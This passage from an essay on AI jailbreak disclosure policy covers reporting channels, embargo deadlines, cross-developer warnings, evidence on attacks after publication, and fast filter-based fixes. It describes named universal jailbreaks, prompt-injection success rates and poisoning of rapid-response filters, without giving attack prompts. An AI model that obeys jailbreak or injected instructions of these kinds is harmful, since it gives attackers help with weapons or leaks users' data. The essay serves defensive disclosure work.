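*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that most of those routes required a confidentiality agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they had. Google directed users to the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they found no acknowledgement, no way to track a report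 and no place to describe a method rather than a single bad answer.

Google says such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, so a bug-reporting programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If Google is right, developers would often fail to fix a flaw within 90 days, however hard they tried. If Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right, developers could make substantial progress in that time, and the lack of a reporting channel is leaving users less protected.

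xAI did have an address for reports about its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of several seriously harmful answers, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received an automated reply and nothing else. This is his own account of one report, and a company can act on a report without answering it. Even so, the finder of a flaw that serious had no way to tell whether anyone had read the message, let alone whether waiting would do any good.

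In an older example from academic research, Boucher and colleagues told several companies about a flaw affecting commercial language systems. Piao and colleagues report that the companies gave little response and that most had not fixed the flaw at the time.

A reporting channel can fail to connect a finder with the right people, as happened with David Kuszmar's jailbreak, Time Bandit. OpenAI had referred him to Bugcrowd, but his report reached the company through CERT/CC, which had a known name, staff who could check the claim, and a standing 45-day deadline. It isn't clear from this case which of these got OpenAI's attention, but the finding that software vendors responded more slowly to bugs that CERT/CC had not disclosed suggests that its name alone has some influence.

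Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that one reason for the silence may be that developers are afraid of creating evidence against themselves. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's record of its model's risks could later help someone suing it to prove negligence. A developer that acknowledges a jailbreak report but does not fix the flaw has shown that it knew about the problem. As evidence that companies worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI. OpenAI later withdrew its support for the bill.

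The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any company left a jailbreak report unanswered for that reason. Understaffing or disorganisation would look the same from outside. The incentive to ignore reports also seems weaker than it first appears, since an unanswered email is still a record, and a court might judge a company that ignored a warning more harshly than one that tried to act on it. A firm publication date would weaken the incentive further, because a developer gains very little by pretending a report never arrived if the finder publishes the report's date along with the flaw.

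Some evidence suggests that AI developers respond to outside pressure. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the US government reportedly suspended access to it over its cyber capabilities, following an alleged jailbreak. Anthropic then opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks remained closed and confidential. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference reflects the amount of external pressure, not the size of the risk.

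A government that suspends a product puts much more pressure on a developer than a finder who sets a 90-day deadline, so this case is weak evidence of how a developer would react to one. It does show that a jailbreak can become very expensive for the model's developer, even if few customers leave over it.

Nobody has yet published figures like Schoen's for jailbreaks. To produce them, developers would have to record when each report arrived, when they changed the model, and whether the change worked when someone else tested it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to publish each model's repair time and the number and severity of reports. If some of those reports carried deadlines and others did not, researchers could at least compare the two groups.

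The software figures give one reason to expect that developers could fix flaws in hosted models in less than 90 days. Browser developers spent about four fifths of the time getting a finished fix to users, a step that the developer of a hosted model can mostly skip. A new filter might take days, though retraining would probably take longer. Either might fail to remove the flaw completely.

### When there are too many reports

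The incentive argument assumes that developers could fix flaws faster if they wanted to. Critics of the shorter deadlines announced in November 2026 reply that many developers can't. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who warned that "the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up". The complaint is about ordinary software, where AI tools have greatly increased the number of bugs people find. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, counted 100,000 in 2026, more than double the total for 2025.

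Anthropic publishes a running count of the bugs that its Claude models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, it had disclosed 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629, or about 12% of those disclosed.

The other 88% were not all overdue, since for many the disclosure period had not ended. Some of the reports were only days old. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers, without the independent check that outside security firms gave the rest, so some may be false alarms. Others may describe real bugs that a maintainer has reason to leave alone, such as one in code that attackers can't normally reach. To judge the deadline, we would need to know how many bugs were still open when their disclosure period ended, and the headline counts don't include that number.

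They do show how quickly a finder with AI tools can fill other people's queues. Suppose a project can repair ten bugs a month and receives fifteen. After a year, sixty are waiting, and a new report will take six months to reach the front. Putting a 30-day deadline on every report won't raise the number of repairs unless the project finds more people or better tools, but it will change their order, perhaps for the worse. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys, whom ITPro also quotes, says some vendors have already complained to Google that when time is short, they work on the bug with a deadline and leave a worse one waiting.

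The simplified example above shows the same risk. If a growing workload makes each repair four times as expensive, the developer facing a 60-day deadline finishes on day 76. It still works much faster than it would if the flaw stayed secret, but users spend 16 days with a public flaw and no repair.

Project Zero disputes that volunteers are failing. Natalie Silvanovich, an engineer on the team, wrote that volunteer projects had fixed every bug it reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, except for one that took 31. This seems to contradict Hutchins. But a maintainer may handle a report from Project Zero first because of who sent it, and the figure doesn't include any delays this causes to other work. Both could be right, because a volunteer can meet one respected team's deadlines for a year while falling behind on everything else, and then quit.

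Lack of capacity excuses some AI developers more than others. A company that sells access to a hosted model can hire people, delay a launch, or restrict a feature until it has a fix. Unlike most volunteers, it also earns money from the product that contains the flaw. If it says it lacks the capacity to respond to a report of a universal jailbreak, that is mostly because it has chosen other priorities, which a deadline is meant to change.

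Money does not remove every bottleneck, though. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can disclose the bugs its models find. By November 2026 it had 37,966 candidates, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Checking whether a jailbreak gives real help with a biological weapon also takes specialists, who are scarce at any salary. Rich companies are not always quick, either. In Schoen's data, the Linux developers fixed bugs in 25 days on average, while Microsoft took 83 days and Oracle 109, although Oracle's figure is based on only seven bugs.

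Some AI developers are in the volunteer's position. A few students who adapt an open-weight model and give it away have no security staff and no revenue to protect. If a finder gives them 30 days to fix a flaw, they may take down the model's page rather than fix the flaw.

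## Who else needs the warning: other developers and builders

A finder who reports a flaw to one developer warns only that company. The flaw may also work on other companies' models, and many products may run on each of those models. Supporters of prompt publication say private reports can't reach everyone who needs to know.

David Kuszmar, who found Time Bandit, also reported a jailbreak he called Inception. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), it worked with almost the same wording on services from eight companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, DeepSeek and X. A second jailbreak in the same notice, reported by Jacob Liddle, worked on all of them except Meta's. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low in severity on its own, but thought their wide reach raised the risk of a serious attack.

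Some severity scales count this reach directly. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scoring guide for Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme, bases a quarter of a jailbreak's score on the share of companies affected. If testers try two jailbreaks on models from five companies, one that works on all five companies' models scores two points higher out of ten than one that works on only one company's, other things being equal.

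*JailBound* (2026) suggests that this kind of transfer is common but far from automatic. It tested attacks developed on one open-weight model, unchanged, on five models from other companies, and they worked between about 21% and 44% of the time. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates are averages over many attacks, so a finder can't use them to determine whether one particular flaw will work elsewhere.

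Newer models differ much more. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, ran 1,500 combinations of publicly documented jailbreak techniques against each of four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. (FAR.AI also tests models for developers, including OpenAI, before release.)

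This result counts against the view that other developers mainly lack a warning. The techniques were already public, so Google and SpaceXAI could have read about them, and according to FAR.AI other developers had already built defences against them. A report of a new technique might still help the two companies, but publication of the old ones had not been enough to get the flaws fixed.

### From the finder to the users

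Suppose a finder discovers a way to make company A's hosted model reveal private documents that a business has given it. The finder has tested no other company's model and reports the flaw only to A. At this point the finder, A, and any reporting platform that A uses know about it.

Suppose a finder reports a flaw to Company A, and Company B sells a competing model with the same flaw. B will learn of the flaw privately only if the finder also tells B, or if A or a coordinator passes the report on. Otherwise B has to find the flaw itself, notice an attack, or wait for publication.

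CERT/CC passed on the Inception report to developers at different times. It notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published its notice on 25 April. The first five companies had 50 days before publication, while X had 17. The notice lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but doesn't give a date when CERT/CC notified Microsoft, which may have heard some other way.

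CERT/CC writes in its published notice that various vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. But it prints only DeepSeek's statement, which regarded the report as a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability, so even a reader of the notice can't tell which services were still at risk.

Downstream developers also need the warning. For example, a travel company has built a customer service chatbot on A's hosted model. A knows the company is a customer and could warn it, but a private report doesn't oblige A to do so. If A repairs the model on its own servers, the chatbot may become safe without the company learning that it was unsafe. But the repair may not reach the chatbot if the company has stayed on an older version of the model to keep its product stable.

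A bank that runs its own copy of an open-weight model is harder to reach, because the model's developer may not know the bank uses it. Publication may be the only way to warn the bank, which must then install a new version itself. If the bank has trained its copy further on its own data, it may have to repeat that training on the new version.

The travel company's customers can't repair the flaw, but they could stop typing passport numbers into the chatbot if they knew about it. Under private reporting, they find out only if the travel company knows and decides to tell them.

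The first developer may not know which of these people to warn. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a useful report should identify the model, its version, and how the finder reached it, for instance through the developer's website or another company's product. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the other details to an open text box.

### What builders can do with a warning

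Downstream developers can protect users without waiting for the model's developer. The travel company could filter the chatbot's inputs and outputs, switch to another model, or cut off the chatbot's access to customer records until A has a fix. It won't do any of this unless it knows about the flaw, which is the best argument for telling people beyond the first developer.

Switching models can make a large difference. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tested how often hidden instructions in a document or web page could take control of different models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open-weight model from Nvidia. But these are general scores, and a particular flaw might work on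 the replacement too. The travel company would also have to retest its whole product on the new model, and a small team may not finish before the original developer ships a fix.

These measures require different information. To withdraw a feature, the travel company needs to know what kind of harm the flaw can cause, how serious it is and which versions have it. To write a filter, it probably needs examples of the attack. The needs of downstream developers are therefore a stronger argument for early notice than for early publication of the whole method.

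### More recipients, more leaks

Telling more people before publication also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a probability q of leaking the flaw during the embargo, the probability that at least one of n recipients does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the flaw, telling eight companies carries about an 8% risk of a leak, and telling a hundred carries about a 63% risk. With a thousand recipients, a leak is almost certain.

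The benefit of warning one more company depends on how many people use its products. The eight companies in the Inception notice serve a very large share of chatbot users, so warning all of them may be worth an 8% risk. The thousandth small builder adds about as much risk as any other recipient but protects far fewer people. The risk may even be higher, because a finder can't check who works at a thousand small companies, and an attacker could pose as a small builder. It makes sense to warn the largest developers privately and to reach most small builders through a public notice.

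Real leaks are hard to count, and even the broken Dirty Frag embargo may not have been one.

Anthropic has decided at least once that wider notice was worth the risk, though for software bugs rather than flaws in models. Organisations that used its unreleased Mythos model to look for bugs originally had to keep their findings within the programme. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, Anthropic later let them tell other exposed companies, open-source maintainers, regulators and the press, subject to the usual norms of responsible disclosure, such as allowing reasonable time for a patch and limiting detail that would help an attacker.

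### Whether developers pass reports on

Much of this would matter less if the first developer routinely told the others. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, coordinators, universities and bug bounty platforms. They found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

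This finding seems inconsistent with their count of eight systems that coordinate with other organisations, which include channels run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But a policy that allows coordination doesn't show how often it happens. Developers might also share reports confidentially, which an outside survey would mostly miss. Given this finding, someone who discovers a flaw has no good reason to rely on a developer to warn its rivals, but the finding can't show that developers never do.

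Finders who want to warn several companies currently have to do most of the work themselves. The forms in the survey have between seven and 53 fields and collect different information. Only CERT/CC's and Google's include a question about whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, although the people who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to decide what to handle first.

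FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built in response, lets a finder send one form to many organisations. The finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs the finder to the proper authorities and ends the form, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise the finder answers at least six required questions and up to about thirty in all.

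FLARE-AI turns the answers into a standard report that other organisations' software can read. The finder can download the report and send it by hand, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI then sends the report to their official email addresses or directly into their systems. When the finder marks a model as affected, FLARE-AI adds that model's developer and other relevant recipients to the list.

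The routing depends on what the finder knows. A finder who has tested only A's model can still send the report to B, but the form provides no way to discover that B's model shares the flaw or to find the travel company or the bank. Longpre and colleagues defer work on flaws that spread through adapted models and through products built on other companies' models. They haven't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

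Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI therefore keeps no copies of reports on its servers by default. That removes one target, but each recipient still holds a copy.

### Announcing a report without the details

In its Reporting Transparency trial, Project Zero names the vendor and product soon after it reports a bug. This is meant to warn downstream companies without telling attackers how the bug works.

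The trial targets what Willis calls the "upstream patch gap", the time between a supplier fixing a bug and the companies that use its component adding the fix to their own products. When a chip company fixes its driver, phone owners remain exposed until the phone maker ships the update and they install it. Phone makers that see an early announcement know to ask the chip company what is coming. Willis concedes that the policy may bring unwelcome attention to vendors with no downstream companies to warn, but says these vendors account for a minority of the bugs Project Zero reports.

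In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) welcomes the extra pressure on vendors but worries that an announcement with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also points out that Google benefits when its announcements reduce confidence in competitors' products. An AI developer that announced flaws in rival models would face suspicion for the same reason.

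For flaws in AI models, a bare announcement would probably cause less panic but do less good. Builders already assume that someone has jailbroken any popular chatbot, so they would learn little from a notice that its developer has received another report. They would need to know at least the flaw's type and severity, and sometimes whether it affects the hosted model or only downloaded copies.

A common severity scale would help. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, proposed one for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it scores how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak covers, and how easy the jailbreak is to use and to discover. This produces a single rating from low to critical, which a finder could publish without revealing the jailbreak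 method. The Forum opened the draft to comments until 21 December and advised against relying on it before then.

### Telling all the developers together

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse to which a finder would submit a jailbreak once. The clearinghouse would rate its severity against a standard that all developers had helped write, then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. All of them would be under the same limited embargo, after which the finder could publish.

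Notifying developers simultaneously would avoid the uneven timetable of the Inception case, where X had a third as much time as OpenAI. The clearinghouse would also help developers exchange defences, for instance by hosting data for training the filters that block jailbreaks. This exchange may be more useful than the warning, given how many known techniques still worked on Gemini and Grok. The clearinghouse would also spare finders from working out which confidentiality terms prevent them from reporting the same flaw to a second company.

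The proposal leaves some hard problems open. Developers would pay for the bounties, so the clearinghouse would depend partly on the companies it grades. It would also have to hold the details of serious jailbreaks that haven't been fixed, so it would need stronger security than FLARE-AI, which doesn't store them. Small builders would presumably still have to wait for publication, because if the clearinghouse told thousands of them, the details would soon leak.

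More than 120 technology organisations in an alliance led by Nvidia have proposed a broader plan. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a draft under which companies would report AI security incidents and near misses confidentially, and affected organisations would receive timely notice. The draft covers open and proprietary systems, but it was still a request for proposals in August 2026, and it deals more with incidents than with jailbreaks that finders report.

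The largest developers already have a private channel for warning each other. In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security purposes, which should reassure companies worried about giving rivals a commercial advantage. The Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if members fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm.

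In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. It gave no figures for how many flaws members had shared, how quickly they had shared them, or how many fixes followed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use this channel.

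Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies shared information through the Forum about attempts to copy their models, and OpenAI confirmed that it took part. But each company loses money when someone copies its model, so this is weak evidence that they would also tell a competitor about a jailbreak.

In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director argued before a US House subcommittee that building on trusted relationships is faster than starting new institutions. He also asked for clear guidance on what competitors may share under antitrust law. He has an obvious interest in the existing channel, but a new clearinghouse would face the same legal question.

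A fast channel is less useful if it leaves out companies that need the warning. Three of the eight companies in the Inception notice (DeepSeek, Mistral and X) are not listed as Forum members. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier model developers, so the builders of ordinary products will have to wait longer.

Membership hasn't guaranteed good defences, either. Google signed the agreement along with Anthropic and OpenAI, yet sixteen months later Gemini 3.1 Pro failed against combinations of known techniques that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood. Perhaps the two companies hadn't shared the defences that worked, or perhaps Google knew about them and hadn't put them into that model. A clearinghouse might help in the first case, but in the second Google would have needed a stronger reason to use what it already knew.

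## When delay protects users

Most people who use a chatbot can do little with a warning about a flaw in the model. They don't control its filters or its version, and they may not know which company's model a product runs on. An attacker, however, can use a published jailbreak immediately by copying the prompt into the chatbot. People who argue for delay conclude that publishing a flaw before the developer has a fix gives a working method to attackers who lacked one and does little to help most users protect themselves.

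The argument for delay fails if attackers already have the flaw, if they would ignore it, or if enough users can protect themselves once they know about it. Researchers have tried to measure how attackers respond to publication, but almost entirely for software bugs.

### Attacks on software after publication

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used honeypots, computers set up only to attract and record attacks. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a honeypot, so attacks are easier to count there than on a working machine. The team took records from 14 honeypots over nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They counted attempts to exploit each of 328 software bugs picked at random from a public catalogue. A bug was "secret" if neither a notice nor a patch had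 appeared, "published" if there was a notice but no patch, and "patched" if both were out.

One of their methods compares how attacks on published and secret bugs changed from one period to the next, and suggests that publication added 0.74 attacks per machine per day. A regression that compares each bug with itself over time estimates an increase of only about 0.11.

The larger figure seems to contain an arithmetic error. Attacks on published bugs fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the average was calculated as if they had risen. Correcting the sign lowers the average to about 0.25, and even that depends on a single comparison in which attacks on the secret bugs happened to fall sharply. The regression estimate is more reliable, but it is small enough that it could be due to chance.

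In a third analysis, which accounts for how long each bug had been public, attacks jumped at publication and then faded. Patches also seemed to help attackers. The first attack came an average of 16 days after a bug and its patch were published together, compared with 40 days when the bug was published alone. Arora and colleagues think that attackers learned how to exploit the bug from the patch and that attackers expected many users to be slow to install it.

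Only 44 of the 328 bugs drew any attacks during the study, so publishing a typical bug had no effect that the honeypots could detect. But honeypots mostly record simple, automated attacks. They miss attackers who target a particular organisation, and they can't measure damage.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) uses a much larger dataset of 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack, at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to a course summary by Bhattacharya. The paper compares bugs that finders disclosed to everyone at once with bugs they first reported privately.

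After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more firms, and firms not yet attacked faced a higher daily risk of a first attack. The total number of attacks was about the same because they started and ended sooner. In LSE Business Review, the two researchers suggest that attacks ended sooner because firms put defences in place faster. They therefore say their results do not necessarily favour limited disclosure.

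Attacks reach more firms after full disclosure, which counts in favour of delay even if the total number of attacks is the same, because a thousand attempts against one firm probably do less damage than one attempt against each of a thousand firms. But an alert records an attempt, which may have failed. Finders also chose which bugs to disclose fully, and attackers may have found those bugs more attractive for reasons the records don't capture.

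Full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many bugs. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may concentrate on periods when security staff are stretched. If so, publishing a software bug immediately may be more harmful now than in 2006, because AI tools have greatly increased the number of reports.

### Attacks with published jailbreaks

Nobody seems to have done a comparable study for jailbreaks. The developer of a hosted model can see attempts to use a published jailbreak but rarely reports how many there are, and nobody can count the attempts on an open-weight model.

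There is good evidence that people share and copy jailbreaks. From early 2023 until some time in 2024, users of the website JailbreakChat uploaded universal jailbreaks and voted on which ones worked, and the site put the most popular at the top. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) used archived copies of the site to simulate how new jailbreaks spread. Votes measure interest, though, and many voters may have been curious rather than malicious.

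Fortune (2025) reports Google's account of a group that tried several publicly available jailbreaks on Gemini to get code for an attack that floods a website with traffic. Computer Weekly adds that Google saw only a "handful" of such attempts and considered them low-effort. Google said its safeguards had held.

These attackers behaved as supporters of delay would expect, though Google said they gained nothing. But Google could only count the attempts it noticed, and a successful jailbreak is harder to notice than a clumsy attempt. Old public techniques can also keep working for a long time, as FAR.AI found when it tested Gemini in 2026.

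Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, to help them troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. They don't say whether the group learned its methods from published research, from social media or by experiment.

The evidence shows that attackers use public jailbreaks, but doesn't show how much harm publishing one more adds. Anyone comparing delay with immediate publication has to assume a figure for that harm.

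### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a finder discovers a flaw in a hosted model. While the flaw is secret, it does no harm until attackers find it themselves, and then it does users 1 unit of harm a day. Publication raises the harm to 2.4 units a day. The harm stops when the developer fixes the flaw.

Attackers find the flaw at a constant rate r per day, as in the rediscovery formula, except that r now counts only attackers. If the finder keeps the flaw secret for T days, the expected harm is:

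H(T) = T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r

T is the harm users would suffer if attackers knew about the flaw from the start. The other term is the average number of days before attackers find it, during which the flaw does users no harm.

Suppose also that the developer takes 60 days to fix a secret flaw but only 10 days to fix a public one. With a 30-day deadline, the developer either finishes on day 30 or misses the deadline and finishes on day 60.

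| What the finder does | Harm if r = 0.01 | Harm if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the flaw secret until a fix on day 60 | 14.9 | 50.0 |
| Publishes at once, fix on day 10 | 24 | 24 |
| Sets a 30-day deadline, which the developer meets | 4.1 | 20.5 |
| Sets a 30-day deadline, fix still comes on day 60 | 76.1 | 92.5 |

When r is 0.01, attackers lack the flaw for about 45 of the 60 days it is kept secret. Immediate publication brings the fix 50 days sooner but still causes more harm than secrecy. When r is 0.1, attackers take only about ten days to find the flaw, and users then suffer 50 days of attacks that they don't know about. Immediate publication then causes less than half as much harm as secrecy. The two choices cause equal harm when r is about 0.019, where attackers take 53 days on average to find the flaw.

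How quickly the developer fixes the flaw after publication matters just as much. At r = 0.01, immediate publication is better only if the fix takes less than about six days. At r = 0.1, the limit rises to almost 21 days. If publication doesn't speed up the repair, it causes 144 units of harm, far more than secrecy does at either rate.

A deadline that the developer meets gives the best result in both columns, because the flaw is fixed early and before attackers can read about it. A missed deadline gives the worst result, because it adds 30 days of public exposure at 2.4 units a day, or 72 units. The finder therefore has to judge how likely the developer is to miss the deadline. At r = 0.01, setting a deadline is better on average than waiting for day 60 only if the chance of a miss is below about 15%. At r = 0.1, a deadline is worth setting if that chance is below about 41%, although immediate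 publication is better still once it passes 5%.

The figure of 2.4 combines two effects that vary a lot between flaws. For example, publication might quadruple the harm to anyone still exposed but prompt 40% of users to protect themselves, which gives 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. If 63% of users could protect themselves, immediate publication would match secrecy even at r = 0.01. That share may be realistic for a flaw that leaks business documents, since businesses can disconnect the model from their files, but not for a jailbreak that helps a scammer, whose victims can't protect themselves by changing how they use the chatbot.

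### When a model is fixed

In the example, all harm stops on the day of the fix. This is rarely true of software, because users still have to receive the patch and install it. *Aftershock* (2026) measured how long security fixes for Linux took to reach Android, which is built on it. Half of the affected monthly versions of Android's core had a given fix within 21.5 days, and 8.5% still lacked it after 90 days. The median for Google's Pixel phones was 181 days, based on only eight cases. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from bugs that are already public but patched on only some devices.

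The developer of a hosted model can avoid nearly all of this delay. Google says that after it saw an attacker misuse Gemini, it shut down the attacker's accounts and other assets and strengthened its filters and the model, none of which required users to install anything.

A developer can also take a hosted model offline, so that nobody can use the flaw while the developer works on a fix. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 after a US government order dated 12 June 2026. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough and suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a method that Amazon researchers used to get past the model's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the method, the government lifted the order on 30 June, and users regained access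 the next day. Under extreme pressure, Anthropic had produced a fix in less than three weeks.

If the model is hosted, private notice also lets the developer look for other people using the method and block them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and concedes that this policy hurts its relations with customers. An embargo protects users better if the developer does this kind of monitoring than if it leaves the report in a queue, where secrecy is the only protection.

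None of these measures works on downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Whether a corrected version helps depends on who benefits from the flaw. A bank whose chatbot leaks customer records wants the new version and will probably install it, but someone who wants instructions for a crime will keep the old version or get a copy from somebody else.

Delay therefore protects users of an open-weight model less than users of a hosted one. It gives the bank time to update, if somebody tells the bank, but it only postpones the misuse of old copies. If people keep using an old version for two years, a 60-day embargo covers about 8% of that time. Keeping the method secret permanently would protect users for longer, but only until someone else finds it.

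### Partial fixes and their costs

A fix for a jailbreak is often a better filter, and filters both miss harmful requests and block harmless ones. Anthropic says its new filter for Fable 5 blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic adds that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might catch anyone who tried that many times. But the 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so a finder can't use it to judge how the filter handles a variation.

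The same filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably innocent, to leave a margin for error. Fortune (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, as calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Some of the people affected are defenders. In a later post about the safeguards, Anthropic says it expects to block authorised security testing along with real attacks until it can better recognise legitimate testers.

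A developer with very little time can nearly always block a jailbreak by blocking a broad range of requests that resemble it, but this also blocks harmless requests. With a few more weeks, the developer can narrow the filter. That is a legitimate reason to ask for a longer deadline, as long as the crude filter protects people in the meantime.

Proving that a fix works is harder still. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes the difficulty of checking reports when the same prompt may produce different answers each time. If a tester can't reproduce a flaw, the tester may have made a mistake, the report may be wrong, or the flaw may appear only about once in a hundred attempts.

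The same difficulty applies after the repair. If a prompt still works 1% of the time, a single test will miss it 99 times out of 100. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 failed attempts in a row. Ruling out a rate of one in ten thousand takes about 30,000. These tests cover only one exact wording, and an attacker can rephrase the prompt in more ways than anyone could try.

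Developers can measure progress without proving that a fix is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four filtering systems by the average number of hours testers need to find a high-risk flaw and by how often each system refuses real users. Measured this way, a fix makes an attack take longer without making it impossible. Anthropic says much the same about Fable 5, and suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If the countdown to disclosure stops only when a flaw is completely removed, the developer might never be able to stop it.

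### How fast a developer can block a jailbreak

Google holds that jailbreaks need long-term work, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough. They seem to be discussing different repairs. Changing a model so that it no longer responds to a kind of manipulation is slow and may never fully succeed, but training a separate filter to detect that manipulation can be fast.

In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed Rapid Response, a fast method for blocking new jailbreaks. When a jailbreak appears, the developer uses an AI system to generate many variations of it and trains a filter on them, so that the filter also catches versions nobody has reported yet. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now use this method in real products, including some of Anthropic's safeguards. It also shows that an attacker can corrupt the examples the filter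 learns from, so developers can't safely leave the process unchecked.

Piet and colleagues tested how a jailbreak filter's accuracy changes over time. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023, and trained the filter on the first month's data. When they left it unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They also tried retraining the filter every week on labels it had generated itself, without any new human labels. With the filter allowed to flag only one harmless request in a thousand, weekly retraining cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%.

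This supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave, at least for jailbreaks that resemble earlier ones. Piet and colleagues say that retraining the main model is so expensive that its built-in defences are often months behind the latest attacks, whereas a developer can update a filter far more often. But the weekly method worked because jailbreaks changed gradually, and they warn that it fails against completely new attacks. They also assumed that attackers would not adapt to the filter, though the attackers a developer most wants to stop probably would. Jailbreaks from 2023 were also simpler than current ones.

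Other researchers want to shorten the process further. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) describes a system that saves each jailbreak it detects during use, pairs it with a refusal, and trains on the result. Such a system can learn only from attacks it detects, so a private report is most valuable when it describes an attack the system would have missed.

Google is probably right that developers can't remove the underlying weakness within 90 days. That doesn't justify an embargo lasting until they do, because a full fix may never arrive. For a hosted model, a few weeks looks like enough time to block a reported technique and some of its variations. The Fable 5 repair fits this estimate, although one case with a government involved is weak evidence. If the developer has made no change by then, the difficulty of fixing the underlying weakness is a poor excuse.

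### When one misuse is enough

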